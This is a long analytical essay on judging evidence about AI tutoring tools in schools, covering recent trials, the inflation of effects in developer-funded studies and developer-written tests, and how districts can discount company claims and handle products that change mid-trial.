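A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI helped in a larger trial. Instructors in applied science and mathematics courses designed their own AI tools, with technical help. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that question students about their reasoning, and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools at once and which would wait a term. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters and compared their scores on exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision.

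Scores rose by 0.26 SD with classes weighted equally and by 0.32 SD with students weighted equally. Engagement and course evaluations showed no detectable change, so a university that looked only at those would have missed the gain.

Li and colleagues had scores from earlier terms of the same classes, so they compared how much each class had changed instead of comparing only this term's grades. This keeps an instructor who always grades harshly or sets hard exams from distorting the result. They excluded classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments had changed, under preregistered rules.

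The trial's sample for measuring learning is still small, at 44 class-terms, and the interval around the 0.26 estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51. Someone who expected an effect of 0.05 SD, based on school software, would raise that estimate to about 0.11, although university courses may differ enough to justify a less certain starting expectation. Each course also used its own exams, so an instructor who had built a tool may have written the exam that tested it.

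Li and colleagues credit the result to letting instructors design the tools, in contrast to studies that imposed a tool on them. They may be right, but they didn't test this explanation, because no class in their trial received a standard chatbot. A keen instructor with a ready-made product and help from a research team might have done as well. The trial also spread 33 types of use over a few dozen classes, too few to show which types another university should copy.

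### Goblins in Arizona

The third study, of Goblins, did not assign students at random. Goblins is a mathematics website where teachers set problems and an AI tutor helps with each step by text, voice or shared whiteboard. About 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Barshay's November article reports that those who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on the end-of-year test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, described this as about three additional months of learning.

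As with the students who followed Khan Academy's recommendations, regular users may differ from the others in ways that earlier test scores don't capture. To solve 50 problems, a student has to turn up, do the work, and have a teacher who sets it. Some teachers in Deer Valley gave Goblins to whole classes and some skipped it, so part of the 0.11 SD could be due to the teachers rather than Goblins. The figure might also be too low, because the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students. These data aren't enough to determine which bias is larger.

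The amount of time students spent on Goblins provides a rough check on the 0.11 SD gain. At the average gain per hour from Khan Academy, 0.11 SD would take about 23 hours of practice, or 39 minutes a week over a 36-week school year. At the rate in the most efficient classrooms, it would take 13 hours, or about 21 minutes a week. Only 6 per cent of the students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week. Either an hour on Goblins produces a considerably larger gain than an hour on Khan Academy, which is possible for a tutor that talks, or some of the 0.11 SD came from something else.

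The same problem can arise in a randomised trial, as it did with Fast ForWord. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams that English students take at about 16. The original evaluation had found that the estimated benefit grew when it counted only tutor users who had answered at least 10, then 20, then 30 questions. The paper treats this pattern only as an idea for future trials, though a company could present it as proof that more use brings more learning.

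The more useful finding from Deer Valley is that half of the students did at least two problems a week on Goblins, whereas only about 5 per cent of students reach the recommended amount for most products. The low target helped. Liu, who worked on both this study and Maryland's, suspects that students liked being able to speak to a cartoon of their own teacher, in Spanish if they preferred. This level of use makes Goblins a good candidate for a proper trial, which Accelerate hopes to commission. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) also promises a synopsis of every evaluation it commissioned that year, including the disappointing ones, so readers will be able to see whether Goblins was typical or the best of those evaluated.

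### Fifty-two strong studies

Schools are already making decisions about AI without better evidence. Accelerate notes that New York and Los Angeles, two of the largest cities, have begun limiting the use of generative AI in class, while Miami-Dade has given more than 105,000 high school students access to Google's Gemini.

The best guide to the rest of the research is the review that Walker and colleagues at Stanford keep up to date. For the March 2026 edition, they found 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800. For the November edition, they went through 868 newer papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. A language model did the first screening, researchers read the 97 papers it selected, and 32 met the standard, bringing the total to 52. Five of the new studies tested tools for students in American schools, while the March edition had no such studies.

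Students seem to learn more when they use AI to understand something than when they have it do the work, but neither use has consistent effects. In two of the new studies, students rated feedback from AI more favourably than feedback from educators, but learned about as much from either. Some gains lasted up to a week, but the review found no evidence on whether they persist much longer.

Findings on how to design AI tutors are also unsettled. Bastani and colleagues found that a tutor limited to hints avoided the harm done by a plain chatbot. But in a newer experiment with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher afterwards than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. A buyer should be wary of a company that cites its tutor's hints as proof that the product teaches.

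"Strong" here describes a study's design, not its precision. In one of the 32 studies, 50 student teachers in Germany analysed physics data with either a chatbot or a spreadsheet, and the review lists no significant difference in what they learned. With 25 people in each group and no adjustment for earlier scores, the confidence interval would extend about 0.55 SD either way, so the study could have missed a large benefit. Other studies on the list had only 20 to 25 participants. Some of the "mixed" results therefore probably reflect chance variation in small samples with similar underlying effects, so the number of studies that found a benefit is weak evidence of whether these systems help.

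One of the new studies is also relevant to Maryland. On an adaptive mathematics platform, it compared problems written as text, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and did worse on the text problems in supervised tests. This supports the idea that outside AI can displace practice, but it doesn't show that a little-used study assistant would cause this.

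### Offering a tutor and getting students to use it

Some researchers read the evidence much more favourably. In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Burns (2026) finds substantial learning gains in all four of the randomised trials the article relies on, which come from Nigeria, the UK and the United States. Burns argues that well-designed AI tutoring can bring individual teaching to far more students. In the Harvard trial, physics students learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-run class, as measured by a test immediately afterwards.

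These results conflict with Tennessee's less than they seem to. Oreopoulos and Low observe that earlier trials of AI tutoring mostly measured what happens once a tutoring conversation has started. The Harvard students had a lesson to complete with the tutor, while students in Tennessee and Maryland had to decide to ask for help, and mostly did not. An AI tutor could explain fractions very well and still barely raise a district's scores if few students ask it for help.

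One way around this is to add the AI to a conversation that would happen anyway. Tutor CoPilot, an assistant for human tutors, is the best example. J-PAL reports that the trial included 783 tutors and 1,013 students. Students whose tutors had its suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was largest for students of the least experienced tutors. Both groups had human tutors on the same service, so the trial isolates what the AI added, which the Khanmigo trial could not do.

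The second example is a trial in five UK secondary schools, where Google and the education company Eedi tested the model LearnLM. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, a chat opened automatically. In some sessions a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM drafted them and a human checked each one before sending it. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* counts this among the trials in which AI within live tutoring improved results. Students with the AI drafts did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone. Schools might therefore get tutoring of the same quality for less money, if checking messages takes less time than writing them.

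Neither trial shows that an unsupervised AI tutor works, although a company selling one may well cite them. Adding a person to encourage students is not enough either. On a reading platform in American elementary schools, human tutors who did this got students to use the software more, but the students' reading scores did not improve. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports the same pattern for human oversight more generally.

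A trial in Taiwan is easy to misquote in a similar way. For five months, 770 high school students took an after-school course in Python, a programming language. Those who got practice problems in an order that adapted to their progress scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam, which they took without AI, than those who got a fixed order. The Hechinger Report notes that this gain was converted into six to nine months of extra schooling, although the course lasted only five. Because both groups had the same AI tutor throughout, the trial is good evidence for adaptive ordering but gives a district deciding whether to buy an AI tutor almost no evidence about whether the tutor works.

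## Adjusting for who paid for the study and who chose the test

A district that asks a company for evidence will often receive a study the company ran or paid for. Such a study can be sound, and a company that wants to know whether its product works has to pay somebody to find out. But on average these studies report larger benefits than independent ones. Studies also report larger benefits when someone with a stake in the product wrote the test. A buyer can roughly adjust for both problems, as long as it doesn't correct for the same exaggeration twice.

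### The developer effect

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, named the larger benefits in company studies the "developer effect". They measured it in evaluations of reading and mathematics programmes collected by the What Works Clearinghouse. They counted an evaluation as a developer's if the programme's maker or seller took part in it or paid for it, even if an outside researcher did all the work.

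The Hechinger Report described the working paper, which the researchers presented in 2019. The paper covered 96 independent studies and 73 with a tie to the developer, going back to 1984. Those with a tie reported benefits about 70 per cent larger on average than the independent ones.

Developers' studies may report larger gains because companies with good products are more willing to pay for research. Comparing studies of the same programme tests this explanation. In the working paper, 18 programmes had both developers' studies and independent ones, and the developers' studies tended to report gains 80 per cent higher. In the published version, developers' effects were an estimated 1.7 times as large within the same programme, after adjusting for other differences between the studies. So if independent researchers found a gain of 0.10 SD, a typical company study of the same product would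 report about 0.17 SD.

The Clearinghouse collects relatively good studies, so the gap does not come from obviously bad research. The figure might be higher for the unreviewed reports that companies post on their own websites. It is also an average over many companies, some of which presumably reported their results honestly.

### How company studies get larger effects

Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there were probably some cases of fraud, but that most developers believe in their products and want a study that shows them at their best. They can get one in several ways without inventing data.

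The simplest way for a company to skew the evidence is to leave failed trials unreported. A government or foundation that pays for a trial expects a report whatever the result, but a company can decide not to release one. Wolf suspects that companies "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away", and Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results more often than independent researchers do.

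Researchers without a product to sell also leave trials unreported, though perhaps less selectively. Bergman and Chowanajin (2026), in *Characterizing the File Drawer*, searched trial registries, funders' records and other sources for randomised trials of programmes that use text messages, phone calls or apps to help parents support their children's schooling. They found 82 trials, 24 of which had no write-up. For test scores, they estimated that researchers write up 87 per cent of statistically significant results and 75 per cent of the rest.

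A difference that small barely changes the average published effect. If the true effect is 0.05 SD and each trial has a standard error of 0.05, the published effects would average 0.052 SD at those write-up rates. For the average to reach 1.7 times the true effect, companies would have to publish every significant benefit and hide about five out of six of their other trials. If the trials were half as precise, hiding three out of four would be enough. Some companies may do that, but it seems more likely that hidden failures are only part of the explanation.

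Another way to get a larger effect is to drop students, as the researchers did in the early trial of Fast ForWord. Timothy Shanahan, a reading researcher, described a study that excluded struggling students who had not finished the programme but kept struggling students in the comparison group. Wolf found a developer study that removed some students after they had been randomly assigned to the programme. Dropping students can make a useless product appear to have a large effect. If researchers leave out the lowest-scoring tenth of the students who had such a product, the average of the rest rises by almost 0.2 SD.

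Researchers also choose which outcomes to report and how strictly to test them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give an example from Meta, which owns Facebook. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10 per cent of the time. Studies of Facebook's possible harms during the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter rule that adjusts for the number of outcomes tested. A 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform was not significant under the stricter rule, but would have been under the rule used for well-being. The stricter rule is better practice when a study tests many outcomes, but a reader who compares the two sets of findings will see Facebook too favourably.

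A weak comparison can also make a product look better. Amira is an AI reading tutor that listens to children read aloud. Education Week (2025) reported that most research on it compares children who used it more with children who used it less, which has the same flaw as the comparisons behind the five-percent problem. A newer study made a better comparison, between elementary students in Louisiana who had Amira and students who did not, and found a small but significant benefit. But Shah, Scanlan and Wall (2025) state in *Amira Learning in Louisiana Public schools* that Amira's maker hired their company, Instructure, to do the research, so Wolf and colleagues would have classed it as a developer's study.

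Finally, a company can choose which schools to write about. *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us* (Bronson, 2026) reports that 28 per cent of eligible students used one AI literacy tool in a North Carolina district, compared with 52 per cent in a Georgia district. Average use of an AI mathematics tutor ranged from 0.7 to 5.6 days a week across schools in a charter network. A company that studied only its most enthusiastic customers could report its results accurately and still mislead an ordinary district.

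### Tests written by people with a stake in the product

The choice of test is separate from funding. A company can pay for a study that uses the state test, and a professor with no commercial interest can invent a teaching method and write the exam that evaluates it. Some instructors may have done this in the trial across 19 universities.

A measure is independent if nobody with a stake in the product designed it. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) compared independent measures with non-independent ones, using studies from the Clearinghouse. According to EdCentral, they had 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies, and sorted the independent measures into broad ones, which cover a whole subject, and narrow ones, which cover part of it. They sorted the rest by whether the programme's developer or the study's researchers wrote them.

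Effects were larger on the non-independent measures, and neither study quality nor how well schools carried out the programmes explained the gap. In an earlier analysis of 645 studies, Cheung and Slavin found that effects were roughly twice as large on tests that the experimenters had made (in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, 2021).

Wolf and Harbatkin's more troubling finding is that the two kinds of test seem to measure mostly different things. If a company's quiz and the state test overlap only a little, even a large gain on the quiz is weak evidence of any gain on the state test. A district could scale the quiz result down and use it if both tests were rough measures of the same mathematical ability.

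Part of the problem is that the comparison group may never have studied what is on the test. Slavin and Madden, in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, give the example of a study of Latin lessons. Students who take Latin will do far better on a Latin test than students who don't, but this shows only that they learned some Latin. If the lessons were meant to improve their English vocabulary, the researchers should test that.

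Slavin and Madden looked at studies that the Clearinghouse had accepted by 2008 and that included a test of content taught only to students in the programme. The average effect on those tests was 0.45 SD in mathematics and 0.51 SD in reading, compared with −0.03 and 0.06 SD on tests that were fair to both groups. There were only 17 studies, and some had just one kind of test, but the gap was about as large in the ten that had both.

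One of these studies shows how much the result depends on the comparison group. It tested Daisy Quest, a program that taught young children to hear the separate sounds in words. Children who used it scored 0.85 SD higher on a test of this skill than children who got no such teaching, but 0.46 SD lower than children whose teachers had taught them the same skill without a computer. The first result would not have been useful to a school that already teaches the skill.

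Leaders of the Clearinghouse defended including such tests by arguing that alignment is a matter of degree, so reviewers cannot draw a clear line. Slavin and Madden reply that reviewers can settle most cases with a few rules. A test is unfair if only one group was taught the material, even if it is a standardised test from an outside publisher. A test that the developer wrote can be fair if both groups were taught the same content and only the method differed, but it is unfair if it has an unusual format that only one group has practised. The last rule applies to many AI tutors, because a test inside the app favours students who have used the app all year.

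### What a broad test can miss

A test closely matched to what was taught can be a good choice. Suppose the tutor spends six weeks on fractions and raises students' chance of getting a fractions question right from 50 to 70 per cent. Only five of the state test's 40 questions are on fractions, so the average score rises by one question. If scores on that test have an SD of 8 questions, the effect is about 0.13 SD. On a fractions test with 20 questions and an SD of 5, the same students gain 4 questions, or 0.80 SD. Both results are correct, and a teacher who wanted help with fractions would be right to care about the second.

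It is hard to distinguish this from a tutor that has rehearsed students on the wording of its maker's test. In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) looked for clues in students' answers to individual questions. Across 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials, effects were 0.14 SD larger on tests written by the trials' own researchers than on independently developed tests.

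A programme that teaches a subject broadly should help students improve on most questions about it, while one that prepares them for particular questions should produce uneven gains. Gilbert and Soland found that tests with more uneven gains tended to show larger effects overall. Adjusting for this unevenness reduced the gap from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, or by about 15 per cent. They found no sign that the tests' reliability or their mix of easy and hard questions explained the rest.

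This leaves most of the gap open to either interpretation. Matched tests may detect real learning that broad tests dilute, as in the fractions example. But if every question on a test resembled the product's exercises, students might improve evenly on all of them, and the unevenness measure would not detect the problem. Gilbert and Soland also cite an analysis in which removing one question cut a programme's measured effect by 40 per cent, so it is worth asking a company for its results on each question.

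In the fractions example, a district could check the five fractions questions on the state test. If students improved on those as well as on the company's test, they probably learned fractions. If they improved only on the company's test, they may have learned its format. A district buying the tutor to raise mathematics scores in general should still base its decision on the whole state test.

Even when every test is independent, effects in SDs are hard to compare. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, Center for Global Development, 2026) examined 197 studies of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Reading one more word per minute counted as 0.03 SD in some studies and 0.55 SD in others. On researcher-designed tests, one more correct answer counted as anywhere from 0.08 to 0.80 SD.

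The standard deviation (SD) depends on the students as well as the test. Where most children cannot read, nearly everyone scores zero, so the SD is tiny and a gain of one or two words looks enormous when measured in SDs. Converting gains from words to SDs changed which programmes appeared most effective. Scores in American middle schools are less tightly bunched, but a company that tests only remedial students, whose scores are close together, gets some of the same advantage.

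Rossiter and colleagues would keep standardised effects but want researchers to report the raw gain and the standard deviation of scores beside them. Only 23 per cent of the papers they examined gave both raw and standardised effects. A teacher can judge a claim such as "students read four more words a minute", and a reader who also has the standard deviation can recalculate the standardised effect.

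### Discounting a company's result

Suppose the tutor's maker sends the district a study that it paid for. It reports a gain of 0.30 SD on the state test, with a standard error of 0.10. Before seeing it, the district expected a gain of 0.05 SD, with an SD of 0.10 around that expectation. (Statisticians call such an expectation a prior. This one is illustrative, and slightly wider than the 0.08 suggested by earlier software trials, to allow for AI tutors being different.) The two combine in the same way as before, which as a formula is:

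best estimate = (m ÷ s² + r ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

Here m is the expected gain, s is the SD around it, r is the reported gain and e is its standard error. Because s and e are both 0.10, the two figures get equal weight:

best estimate = (0.05 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.175 SD

That calculation treats the study as independent. If the district first divides the reported gain by 1.7 to allow for the developer effect, it gets 0.30 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.18, and then:

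best estimate = (0.05 + 0.18) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.11 SD

The company advertises a gain of 12 points on the district's test, where one SD is 40 points, but the district should plan on a gain of between 4 and 5. With the narrower prior of 0.08, the discounted estimate would be 0.10 SD instead of 0.11 SD.

These figures are approximate. Strictly, dividing the gain by 1.7 should shrink its standard error too, which would raise the final estimate to 0.14. Leaving the standard error at 0.10 roughly allows for not knowing how much this particular company exaggerates. If part of the developer effect comes from publishing lucky results, the prior already corrects for some of it, so 0.11 may be slightly too low.

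If the company had used its own test, the district would usually be wrong to divide by both 1.7 for the funding and 2 for the test. Companies often both pay for the study and write the test, so the two discounts partly measure the same thing.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a company's own test doubles the measured effect and that who pays for the study makes no difference. The true gain on an independent test is 0.10 SD. Independent researchers always use independent tests, so they find 0.10. Companies use their own tests in 70 per cent of their studies, so their average result is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.17 SD. Company studies report effects 1.7 times as large, but only because of the tests. A district that adjusted a company's result of 0.20 for both the test and the funder would divide it by 3.4 (2 × 1.7) and get 0.06, although the true gain is 0.10.

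Nobody knows how much the two effects overlap in real studies. The best approach is to ask for the result on an independent test and discount only for the funding. If the company has results only from its own test, dividing once by about 2 is more defensible than dividing twice, although Wolf and Harbatkin's findings suggest that the answer will be unreliable whatever the district divides by.

### Company ties in technology research

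A district can discount a study for its funding only if it knows who paid, and in technology research readers often can't tell. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period for which each journal requires disclosure.

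They found ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could have identified a link from the paper itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties. Editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. The true figures are probably higher, because only 14 per cent of the years of company funding listed on editors' CVs appeared in public records.

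A tie to a company is not evidence that a result is wrong. The researchers counted ties to any of the four companies, so a Microsoft grant counted as a tie for a paper about Facebook. They did not measure whether papers with ties reported more favourable results. They found that ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms work. If company money influences which questions researchers ask, discounting the results of papers with ties cannot correct for it, because studies that were never done have no results to adjust.

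No one seems to have estimated the developer effect for AI products yet. The figure of 1.7 comes from school programmes that mostly predate generative AI, and the disclosure figures come from social media. AI companies might exaggerate more, because they can quickly try many versions of a product and report on the best, or less, because journalists and rival researchers watch them closely. Sorting the 52 studies in Walker and colleagues' November review by who paid and who wrote the test would be a useful start. But the studies cover such different tools that the comparison would be rough, and few products have both a company study and an independent one.

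### When companies publish against their interest

Companies can fairly answer that some of this research would not exist without them, because they hold the usage records and can randomly give a new feature to half of their users at almost no cost. Google's trial of LearnLM needed both the model and a platform to run it on. Companies also sometimes publish results that make their products look bad, as when Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic found that programmers learned less with an AI assistant.

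A buyer who ignored all company research would lose a lot of information, but can't tell from a few unflattering papers how many others a company has kept back. In their paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and O'Connor point out that company scientists usually need permission to publish. They cite a study in which Facebook employees reported that banning several key accounts had reduced hate speech. Facebook had presumably tried other methods over the years, but Bak-Coleman and O'Connor knew of no published Facebook study of a method that had failed.

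They also cite four Meta employees who alleged in 2025 that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. A company that can withhold research on harms can also withhold a trial showing that its tutor had no effect.

A company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own product's failure, so a district can take an unflattering result more or less at face value. It should discount flattering results, but less so when the company could not have suppressed or reshaped them.

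### Preregistration, disclosure and outside analysts

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before seeing the results. The plan states which students will count, which outcome matters most and how the researchers will analyse that outcome. A professional society for education researchers opened a registry for these plans in 2018. Wolf and colleagues recommend preregistration because it makes it harder to pick the best outcome afterwards.

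Registration also makes unreported trials easier to find. Bergman and Chowanajin could count 24 trials that no one had written up only because registries, grant reports and other records showed that someone had planned them. But registering a trial did not ensure that anyone wrote it up. Schools are unpredictable, so researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from the registered plan, but readers will notice only if they compare the plan with the paper. A company can also run several private trials first and register only the design it already knows will give a good result.

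Disclosure takes less work. Wolf often had to contact researchers to learn who had funded a study, when each paper could have included that in a sentence. Disclosure would let a buyer discount the results accordingly, but it would not make the study more accurate. The social media findings also suggest that requiring disclosure does little unless somebody checks.

Hiring an outside analyst helps if the analyst is free to publish. A company that pays the analyst, owns the report and chooses whom to hire next time still has a lot of influence, even if nobody asks the analyst to change a number. It is better for a third party to pay, though the researchers still depend on schools and companies for data. Bronson, who manages research grants at Accelerate, writes that the hardest obstacles in its AI studies were data-sharing agreements, ethics reviews and getting partners to cooperate.

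### Accelerate's programme

Accelerate's studies of AI products in 2025–26 combine several of these remedies. The non-profit gave grants to ten products and paired them with outside researchers. Nine of the ten studies had comparison groups. Accelerate says the studies included about 21,000 students in 14 states. It also says that every company and district whose results it reports agreed to be measured before knowing the findings.

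Accelerate has promised to report on every study, so a company can do little to hide a failure. But the companies may not be typical, because they had to be willing to take part and Accelerate chose products that schools were already using. Accelerate also funded quasi-experiments, in which even an evaluator with no stake in the product has to account for differences between users and non-users.

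The LitLab study illustrates what the safeguards can and can't do. LitLab records young children reading aloud, scores their accuracy and speed, and shows the results to their teacher. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) reports that children in an Arkansas district who used it for 14 weeks scored 6.38 points higher on the state literacy test than similar children who did not, an effect of 0.38 SD (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.60). Neither LitLab nor the researchers designed the test, and the researchers had registered their plan.

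The effect is still suspiciously large. The median child used LitLab for a little over four hours, about half of what the researchers had planned. The 18 teachers had volunteered and the families had opted in, so the children may have had keener teachers and more reading at home. The only measure of the children's initial reading ability was a rating of "ready" or "at risk", which is too coarse to match them closely. The researchers left out about 27 per cent of the LitLab children because they had no close match. Most of these were white second-graders, so the result may not apply to children like them.

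The researchers also changed the main outcome from scores on specific reading skills to the overall score, because the skills differ by grade and they wanted to combine the grades. On the skills in the original plan, all nine estimates were positive, but none was significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The reason for the switch is sensible, and the samples for each skill were small. But without the registered plan, readers might never have known that the main outcome had changed.

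Using the same calculation as before, with the prior of 0.05 SD, a district's best estimate of LitLab's effect would be about 0.19 SD. With a prior of 0.16 SD, which Accelerate gives as the average effect in studies of reading technology, it would be about 0.25 SD. The district has no reason to divide by 1.7, because LitLab did not pay for the study or write the test. But neither estimate adjusts for the volunteers, so the true effect could easily be lower.

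EDSI, a research group at the University of Maryland that evaluated Goblins and another AI tool, Podsie, expects to share its findings in late 2026 and early 2027. All ten product names have been public since Accelerate announced the grants, so anyone can notice if a report never appears.

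## Testing a product that keeps changing

A trial that lasts a school year or two can finish after the company has replaced the product. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo from 2024 to 2026, but in January 2025, midway through the first year, Khan Academy decided to rebuild both the tutor and the surrounding practice platform. Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* describes a pilot of the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts in 2025–26. Khan writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that all its partner districts are using that version this school year. When the trial came out in August 2026, superintendents could no longer get the version it had tested.

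The old Khanmigo mostly waited for students to write to it and withheld answers. Barshay reports that the new one offers little more than a hint before a student tries a problem, but opens by itself after a wrong answer and works through the problem with the student. Schools can also switch it off. Khan Academy has added a queue of assignments, rewards for students and new dashboards for teachers.

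In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan argues that the disappointing results concern only the first version of Khanmigo, but he also cites decades of data as proof that Khan Academy itself works. Any company would like to keep citing its good results and dismiss its bad ones as outdated, so a buyer should check whether the product has changed since either set of results was collected. Khan's distinction is partly fair, because the tutor has changed more than the exercises have. But the older results depended on how much students practised, which the new assignments and rewards could also change.

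It is a mistake to credit a new AI feature with an old product's results. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), by EdReports, an organisation that reviews teaching materials, examined the public claims of ten companies. The companies often cited research on their established products, but that research rarely covered the AI feature and often predated it. Only one company cited outside evidence on student outcomes for its AI tool. Accelerate summarised this as evidence that "rarely transfers" to AI features, but EdReports found only that the evidence rarely covered them. Without a test, nobody knows whether it transfers. A homework program that works because students correct their own mistakes could become less effective if a chatbot started correcting the mistakes for them.

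### When an old result still applies

A result from an old version is a good guide to a new one if the new version keeps the parts that produced the effect. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* points out that models and screens change quickly, while functions such as adaptive practice and feedback change more slowly. A buyer therefore needs to know which parts produced the effect.

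Khanmigo is unusually well documented in this respect. Oreopoulos and Low had access to its logs, and Khan Academy has published a summary of its product tests from October 2025 to April 2026. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisation's methods and some of the tests in more detail.

| Part | Change or contrast | What followed | Source |
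|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A faster model for checking the mathematics | Replies came 0.3 seconds sooner, with no loss of accuracy | Khan Academy |
| Interface | The tutor opened by default from 29 January 2026 | No detectable change in how often students wrote to it | Oreopoulos and Low |
| Instructions | The checking system analysed only the student's own steps | The tutor gave away 85.5 per cent fewer answers, but students' active engagement fell by 18 per cent | Udeshi and colleagues |
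| Setting | Compulsory sessions instead of ordinary use | 10.8 hours of practice in the trial's second year, compared with a few hours a year for the median American user | Oreopoulos and Low |

(Khan Academy's summary gives a figure of 50 per cent, not 85.5, for what seems to be the same change in instructions.)

The setting probably mattered most in the Tennessee trial, because students gained about as much as practice alone would produce. A district can reasonably expect a similar gain from a different model if it keeps the same exercises and compulsory sessions, but it should expect less if it only gives students accounts, even for the version used in the trial.

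A stronger model would not have solved the problem of low use. Students wrote to Khanmigo in 9,362 of the 56,362 exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, or 17 per cent. If those conversations did some good, and extra ones would be equally useful, then doubling the benefit of each conversation would help as much as getting students to use the old model in 34 per cent of those sessions, and less than getting them to use it in half. Better models could also attract more use, perhaps by talking or by looking at a student's working, but someone would have to test that.

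The change in January 2026 suggests that making the tutor more visible is not enough. In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer recounts that Khanmigo began as a small icon in the corner and later expanded a second after the page loaded to ask whether the student needed help. The redesign goes further by starting a conversation after a mistake. The best evidence for this approach is from the trial of a different product, Numi. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports that, among students who had to get three answers in a row right, the gain from Numi's AI was about 3 percentage points a week later and only marginally significant.

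Khan also told Barshay that he plans to give students credit for redoing a problem with Khanmigo's help. This would probably increase use, but it might give students less reason to learn from the conversation. In the Numi trial, the AI seemed to help most when students knew they would have to solve the next problems themselves.

A district can include a redesign in the calculation it used for earlier results. After the Tennessee trial, it expected a gain of 0.06 SD, with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 0.03. Suppose it thinks the redesign could have moved the effect by about 0.05 SD in either direction. The two uncertainties combine as squares:

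new uncertainty = √(0.03² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.06 SD

The district should still expect about 0.06 SD from the new version, but anything from −0.06 to 0.18 is now plausible. If the redesign could have changed the effect by 0.08 SD, the district would be slightly more uncertain than it was before the trial, and the old result would be of little use.

### How medical device regulators handle updates

Makers of medical devices have a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a company significantly changes a device the agency has already cleared or approved. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains how a company can avoid making a new submission for every update by filing a "predetermined change control plan".

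FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance also covers when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

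No regulator does this for AI tutors in American schools, but a district could write a similar plan into its contract. The company would list the changes it expects to make during the year, such as a newer model or a voice feature, and the test each must pass before students get it.

It is hard to find a quick test that predicts learning. A company whose software reads X-rays can run a new version on stored X-rays with known diagnoses. Khan Academy can similarly test a new version of Khanmigo on 63 past exchanges in which the tutor gave away the answer, to see whether it makes the same mistake. But this tests a single reply, and a tutor's effect depends on what the student does next. Udeshi and colleagues therefore rely mainly on experiments with real students.

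### Experiments inside the product

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Khan Academy ran about 20 such tests of its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in six months, covering more than 15 million conversations. One of its main measures is whether a student who has just had help from Khanmigo gets the next problem on the same skill right without it. Giving the tutor a summary of the student's recent answers improved this measure by 3.4 per cent, and having it offer a review of skills the student had missed improved it by 2.7 per cent. Adding examples of different problem types to the tutor's instructions had no effect. Udeshi and colleagues report that changes to the tutor affect their measures within one or two weeks.

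These tests are a good way to choose between two versions of Khanmigo, but both groups have it, so a district can't use the results to decide whether to buy it. Most of the tests also randomise conversations rather than students. The same student may get one version on Monday and the other on Tuesday, so nobody can attribute an end-of-year score to either.

The measure could mislead because it includes only students who try the next problem without help. If a new version led struggling students to ask for help again, they would no longer be counted, and the version would look better than it was.

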